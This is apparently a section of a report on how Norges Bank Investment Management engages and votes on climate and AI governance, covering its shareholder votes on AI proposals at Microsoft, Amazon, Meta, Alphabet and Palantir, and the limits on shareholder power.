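By its own assessment, NBIM is good at getting its message across to companies but has so far been much less successful at getting them to change. Some of the gap will close as the dialogues continue, because many of the "impact" objectives were too recent to judge.

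To get around that problem, NBIM compared two groups of companies, those it had engaged and those it had not. Of 59 engaged companies that had no credible net zero target when the dialogue began, 17 percent had set one by May 2025. A target counted if the Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body, had validated it or if it met NBIM's own criteria, which included cutting emissions by at least 90 percent by 2050.

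The first control group consisted of a matching company for each of them, from the same country and industry and with similar size and emissions. Only 7 percent of this group set a target. The second group consisted of companies whose emissions were just too low for NBIM's list. The share of this group that set a target was 16 percent counting from October 2021, 4 percent from January 2023 and 2 percent from April 2023.

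These percentages represent very few companies. In the first comparison, about ten engaged companies set targets and about four of the others did, so the gap could be due to chance. The 16 percent figure slightly disadvantages NBIM in the comparison, because that group had the whole period to act while most of the 59 dialogues began later. The 2 percent figure makes NBIM look better than it should, because it leaves out companies that set targets before April 2023, when 26 of the dialogues had already started.

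NBIM acknowledges that it cannot separate its own influence from that of regulators, competitors and other investors. Of the engaged companies, 17 percent were on the list of Climate Action 100+, a large investor coalition, compared with 7 percent of the first control group, so others may deserve some of the credit.

NBIM's example of a North American steelmaker shows how hard it is to tell whether an investor caused a company to change. NBIM had talked to the company for years. In September 2023 it sent its new climate plan and asked for a meeting, then followed up for two months. A few days before the meeting, the company announced a net zero target, new interim targets and a detailed transition plan. NBIM presents this as a sign of what persistence can achieve. It may be right, but a steelmaker is unlikely to write such a detailed plan in two months, and the company may have been about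 to publish it anyway.

NBIM writes every year to companies that report poorly on sustainability. Of those it contacted in 2022, 44 percent had improved their reporting by the end of 2023, and they improved more than companies it had not contacted, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2023*. But NBIM picks the weakest reporters, which have the most room to improve, so the letters may not explain the difference.

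These findings may not apply to AI, because none of the 59 companies in the comparison was a technology company. In the wider set of climate dialogues, 29 percent of objectives for technology companies were fully or partly achieved, compared with 54 to 68 percent in other sectors. Almost half of the technology objectives showed no progress. Climate is a side issue for many software companies, so they might take questions about AI more seriously, but they might also resist them harder because they make their money from AI.

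NBIM fully or partly achieved 62 percent of its climate objectives at large companies but only 31 percent at small ones, though the small-company figure is based on just 36 objectives. This raises doubts about Federated Hermes's approach, since a small company may agree to a meeting more readily but still lack the staff to act on it.

A similar test for AI would need an outcome that outsiders can check, such as a published human rights assessment or a named board committee, and a set of comparable companies that investors had not approached. Such companies are hard to find among the largest AI developers, because there are only a handful and L&G, NBIM and the coalition have all targeted big technology companies. A test would be easier among hospitals, insurers or retailers that use AI.

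NBIM could now use the method from its climate study to find out how often its staff have asked companies about responsible AI since 2023, and whether they asked about more than the business opportunity. For that study, it used ten language models to analyze the notes of 31,971 company meetings from 2015 to 2024, marking where climate came up and how thorough the discussion was.

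## How the expectations are used in votes and divestment

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) keeps its meetings with companies private but publishes its votes. Since 2021 it has done so five days before each shareholder meeting where practicable, with a reason whenever it votes against the board. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 meetings and followed the board's recommendation on 94 percent of the proposals.

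Most of those votes concerned routine matters such as electing directors and approving pay. AI comes up mainly in shareholder proposals. In the United States these are mostly advisory, so a board can ignore a proposal even if it passes. They are also easy to file there, since owning $2,000 of shares for three years is enough. That is partly why the US accounts for 65 percent of environmental and social proposals at companies in the fund.

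### NBIM's rule for shareholder proposals

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting* (2025) describes a three-stage test for shareholder proposals. NBIM first asks whether the issue is material to the company. It then asks how prescriptive the proposal is, because it does not want shareholders to take over the board's responsibility for strategy and daily management. Finally, it considers the proposal's scope and what the company has already done, compared with its peers and with NBIM's published expectations.

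NBIM is likely to support a shareholder proposal that asks for a report on a serious risk the company barely discusses. It will probably not support one that asks the company to adopt a particular strategy by a particular date, even if it shares the underlying concern. NBIM has the most room for judgement when it decides whether a company already does enough.

In some areas NBIM also applies a lower standard when voting than it sets in its expectations, because it wants to vote against the companies that fall furthest short. A company can therefore fall short of the AI view without NBIM voting against it. At the largest holdings, the portfolio managers who invest in the company may help decide the vote. In 2025 they took part in voting decisions at 613 companies, which made up 64 percent of the equity portfolio by value.

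### Votes on AI at four technology companies

The table shows how NBIM voted on proposals about AI and data centres at five meetings. None of the proposals passed. The last column gives the share of votes in favour, or just the outcome. The percentages come from *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), a study by the research firm Morningstar, and *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote.

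| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | NBIM's vote | NBIM's reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | AI for oil and gas production | Against | Not a material risk | 10% |
| | AI misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short | 19% |
| | Data used to train AI | Against | No significant gaps | 36% |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gaps | 20.1% |
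| | Board oversight of AI's human rights risks | Against | No significant gaps | Failed |
| | Data used to train AI | Against | No significant gaps | Failed |
| Amazon, May 2026 | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gaps | 18.4% |
| Meta, May 2026 | Data used to train AI | Against | No significant gaps | 10.2% |
| | Data centres and climate commitments | Against | No significant gaps | 6.9% |
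| | Data protection in AI chatbots | For | Disclosure falls short | Failed |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Emissions goals and AI's energy demand | Against | No significant gaps | 7.4% |
| | AI's water use | Against | No significant gaps | Failed |
| | AI oversight by the audit committee | Against | No significant gaps | 3.7% |
| | AI misinformation | For | Disclosure falls short | Failed |
| | Data used to train AI | Against | No significant gaps | 12.3% |

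The most popular of the three AI proposals at Microsoft asked for a report on the risks of using outside data improperly to train AI, and on what the company was doing about them. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) saw no significant gaps and opposed it. Aberdeen, a British asset manager, voted in favour because Microsoft had promised to prevent copyright infringement but had not set out a detailed strategy.

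L&G has similar expectations to NBIM but disagreed with it on two of the three. It supported the report on training data and opposed the one on misinformation, because it considered Microsoft "a leader in its disclosures" on the risks of generative AI. Neither investor gave enough detail for an outsider to tell which had the better case.

NBIM has voted fairly consistently across companies. It also supported misinformation proposals at Microsoft in 2023 and at Alphabet and Meta in 2024, and it opposed a training-data proposal at Apple in 2025. Its opposition to the energy and water proposals fits the AI view, which includes no expectations on either topic.

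Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM) votes on training data are less consistent with its AI view, in which it asks companies to explain how they train their systems. NBIM may think the large developers already explain enough. In 2026 it gave the same standard reason for its vote at Meta as it had for its vote at Microsoft, without naming any disclosure by Meta that it found sufficient.

The votes on board oversight are more surprising, since board accountability is the first thing NBIM asks for. Besides the two proposals in the table, it opposed one at Alphabet in 2024 to make the audit committee responsible for AI and one at Amazon to create a committee on AI and human rights. NBIM found no significant gaps at Amazon in 2024 and 2025 or at Alphabet in 2026, instead of calling these proposals too prescriptive. Few shareholders supported the Alphabet proposal. Glass Lewis suggests that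 investors hesitate to overrule a board without a clear problem to fix, and that some may worry about overloading audit committees.

### Human rights votes at Alphabet, Palantir and Microsoft

NBIM has also supported proposals about how governments use technology companies' products. One, at Alphabet in June 2026, was for a report on whether gaps in the company's oversight could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship and targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. More than 40 investors backed the proposal, but together they directly held less than 1 percent of the company, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026).

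Alphabet replied that its disclosures were already meaningful. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens objected that the proposal singled out Israel. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the investors, told Nolan that NBIM's support showed the concern went beyond "a handful of investors picking on Alphabet".

NBIM states on its voting pages that its purpose in publishing its votes is not to influence other shareholders. But in the fund's report on 2025, Smith Ihenacho wrote that "others take notice" when it publishes them. NBIM is working with two Swiss universities to find out whether publishing votes early affects the results.

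In June 2026, NBIM supported all three shareholder proposals at Palantir, which supplies data-analysis software to the Pentagon, immigration agencies and Israel's military. The proposals were for an outside assessment of human rights due diligence, a human rights impact assessment and a report on political contributions. ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* (2026), a Bloomberg story, presented the votes as a sign that the fund was becoming more political. Amnesty and several Norwegian parties had criticised the fund's investment in Palantir.

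NBIM gave a financial reason for supporting the due diligence proposal. Its entry for the meeting in *Vår stemmegivning*, the Norwegian version of its voting records, uses the same paragraph on disclosure as its entry on misinformation at Microsoft. NBIM also voted for all seven directors, including the founders Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel.

Half a year earlier, NBIM had opposed a similar proposal at Microsoft. Shareholders wanted the company to assess its human rights due diligence after reports that the Israeli military had used its products for mass surveillance, according to Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*. NBIM may have judged Microsoft's reporting to be better than Palantir's, which would fit its rule. Political pressure could also have played a part, but NBIM gives standard reasons for its votes, so it is hard for an outsider to tell.

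The Microsoft proposal won over 26 percent of the vote and returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026. It concerns whether customers such as armed forces misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud technology, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

### Does NBIM cite its AI view?

The reasons in the table refer to NBIM's global voting guidelines and its general positions on sustainability reporting and shareholder proposals, but not to the August 2023 view on AI. Where NBIM opposes a proposal because it sees no significant gaps, it adds that it assesses companies against its "public expectations on environmental and social issues", without specifying which ones.

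NBIM could cite its view on AI when explaining votes, as it has done with its August 2024 view on corporate lobbying and political donations. In its voting review for the first half of 2025, NBIM explained that "in line with our view" it broadly supports proposals for more disclosure on lobbying and donations, and it voted for more than 80 percent of them. The review has no such passage on AI. Since 2024 NBIM has also published longer explanations for selected votes, but the AI votes in the table have only the standard text.

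NBIM's AI view may still influence its votes, and its support for reports on misinformation and chatbots is compatible with that view. But a company that lost NBIM's vote could not tell from the stated reason which part of the view it had failed to meet. Railpen makes the connection clearer by putting its AI expectations in its voting policy.

### Falling support for AI proposals

Stewart and Meng examined 15 AI proposals at American companies from December 2023 to February 2025. On average, 30 percent of independent shareholders (those who are not founders, executives or directors) supported them, almost double the 16 percent for environmental and social proposals in general.

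European asset managers were much more favourable than American ones, supporting 77 percent of the AI proposals on average against 30 percent. BlackRock supported one of the 15, and State Street and Vanguard supported none. L&G supported 11 and NBIM nine. (Both totals may be one too high, because the study also quotes each of them explaining a vote against a proposal at Alphabet that its table records as a vote in favour.)

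L&G was more willing than NBIM to support changes to the board. In 2024 it voted for a proposed AI committee at Amazon, citing the need for board oversight and education, which are also in its published expectations. But it opposed giving Alphabet's audit committee formal responsibility for AI because it thought the existing structure was adequate.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta has since fallen sharply, from 21.4 percent in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Meanwhile, the number of AI proposals filed by shareholders rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025, according to the PRI. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Makinde and Lee counted about 55 in the US and Canada over the same two years, presumably because they define an AI proposal more broadly.

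NBIM also supports fewer sustainability proposals overall. IPE (2026) reports that the number fell from 160 in 2024 to 73 in 2025, or from 34 to 23 percent of those it voted on. NBIM attributes this to a decline in quality, with many proposals "misdirected or lacking materiality". That can explain only part of the drop, because NBIM also had fewer proposals to vote on, 316 instead of 472. At the 2024 rate of support, it would have backed about 107 proposals in 2025. The smaller number of proposals therefore accounts for roughly 53 of the drop of 87, and NBIM's lower rate of support for the other 34.

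There is some evidence that the quality of proposals did decline. The share of US environmental and social proposals that received less than 5 percent support rose from 8 to 27 percent in five years, according to *ESG Shareholder Resolutions* (Stewart, 2025). But low support doesn't necessarily mean a proposal is bad. Six large American managers cut their support for even the better-supported proposals from 46 percent in 2021 to 18 percent in 2025, while six large European managers, including NBIM and L&G, stayed at about 90 percent.

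NBIM supported nine of the 15 AI proposals in Stewart and Meng, but only two of the 12 later proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in the table. This drop does not show that NBIM has become less willing to press companies on AI, because ten of the 12 concerned training data, energy, water or board oversight, and NBIM had already opposed proposals on training data and board oversight in the earlier group.

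### Limits on shareholder power

The founders of Meta and Alphabet own less than a fifth of either company by value, but special shares with ten votes each give them 60.8 percent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 percent at Alphabet. If every other shareholder at Meta supported a proposal that Mark Zuckerberg opposed, it would get 39.2 percent and fail. In 2024, 54 percent of Meta's independent shareholders voted for a report on AI misinformation, but only 17 percent of all votes were in favour.

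In June 2025 the Danish pension fund AkademikerPension and other investors asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Schelde (2025), in *Alphabet 2025 Annual Meeting of Stockholders Statement on Proposal Number 12*, told the meeting that shareholders had been raising the subject with the company since 2021. Despite those years of engagement, the proposal won 37.7 percent of the independent vote but 14.3 percent overall.

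NBIM votes for equal voting rights at Meta and Alphabet. In 2026 that proposal got 26.5 percent of the vote at Meta and 31.2 percent at Alphabet. At each company most shareholders other than the founders supported it, but the founders can use their extra votes to block it.

Getting a proposal onto an American ballot has also become harder. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued guidance that let companies exclude more proposals. The number that reached a vote fell from 647 to 502 in the year to June 2025, and environmental and social proposals fell by 40 percent.

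The SEC then stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude proposals. In 2025, before the change, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals. The SEC's staff agreed to only five of those exclusions, sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Alphabet and Meta together tried to exclude only one that year.

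Companies may soon have more say over whether shareholders can file proposals. In September 2026, as the SEC was moving to end federal oversight of these votes, Microsoft agreed to preserve the right to file through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

These votes do not apply to AI developers whose shares are not listed. NBIM can question the listed companies that finance such developers or sell their models.

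### Votes against directors, divestment and exclusion

In 2025 NBIM voted against directors at 35 companies that it considered to have heightened sustainability risks. Of these votes, 28 concerned environmental failures and seven concerned social ones. NBIM does not list AI as a reason for any of them.

Norges Bank Investment Management voted against directors at the big AI companies for other reasons. It opposed Satya Nadella's re-election at Microsoft in 2024 because he was both chair and chief executive, and it withheld support from John Elkann at Meta in 2026 because it doubted he had enough time for the job. It supported every director at Amazon in May 2025 and at Alphabet a year later.

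NBIM can go further through risk-based divestment, selling or avoiding a company because it thinks a sustainability or governance risk could cost the fund money. It made 58 such decisions in 2025. The largest groups were companies in markets with a high risk of human rights violations (19) and those classed as "other" (15). Another five decisions concerned poor management of risks to consumers, the subject of the formal expectation document that mentions AI. One of those five could involve AI, but NBIM's breakdown has no AI category and its published examples concern other industries.

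The method also suits small companies better than large ones, because NBIM has to stay close to its benchmark. Selling a small farm commodities producer barely moves the fund away from that benchmark, but selling Microsoft would create one of its largest deviations.

Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics, an independent body appointed by the finance ministry, recommended companies for exclusion on ethical grounds, and Norges Bank's executive board decided. The board announced ten exclusions that year before the government suspended the system. Under the temporary rules, Norges Bank can readmit companies but not exclude new ones. Critics said the change protected the fund's holdings in technology companies with ties to Israel, according to The Next Web's *Norway's $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir*.

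A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, proposed a new system on 15 October 2026. It would give Norges Bank more responsibility for following up companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026) reports that it would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones and allow investment in companies that make nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France. The proposal on nuclear weapons drew immediate and angry criticism, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

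The financial exception could matter a great deal for AI if the government adopts it. Excluding a large technology company would probably cost the fund more than excluding almost any other company, so the financial argument for keeping it would be unusually strong.

NBIM has not publicly named AI governance as the reason for any divestment or exclusion. The nearest cases are sales of Palantir shares by two other investors, the largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, and the Norwegian manager Storebrand. Storebrand objected to Palantir's sales to Israel for use in occupied Palestinian territory.
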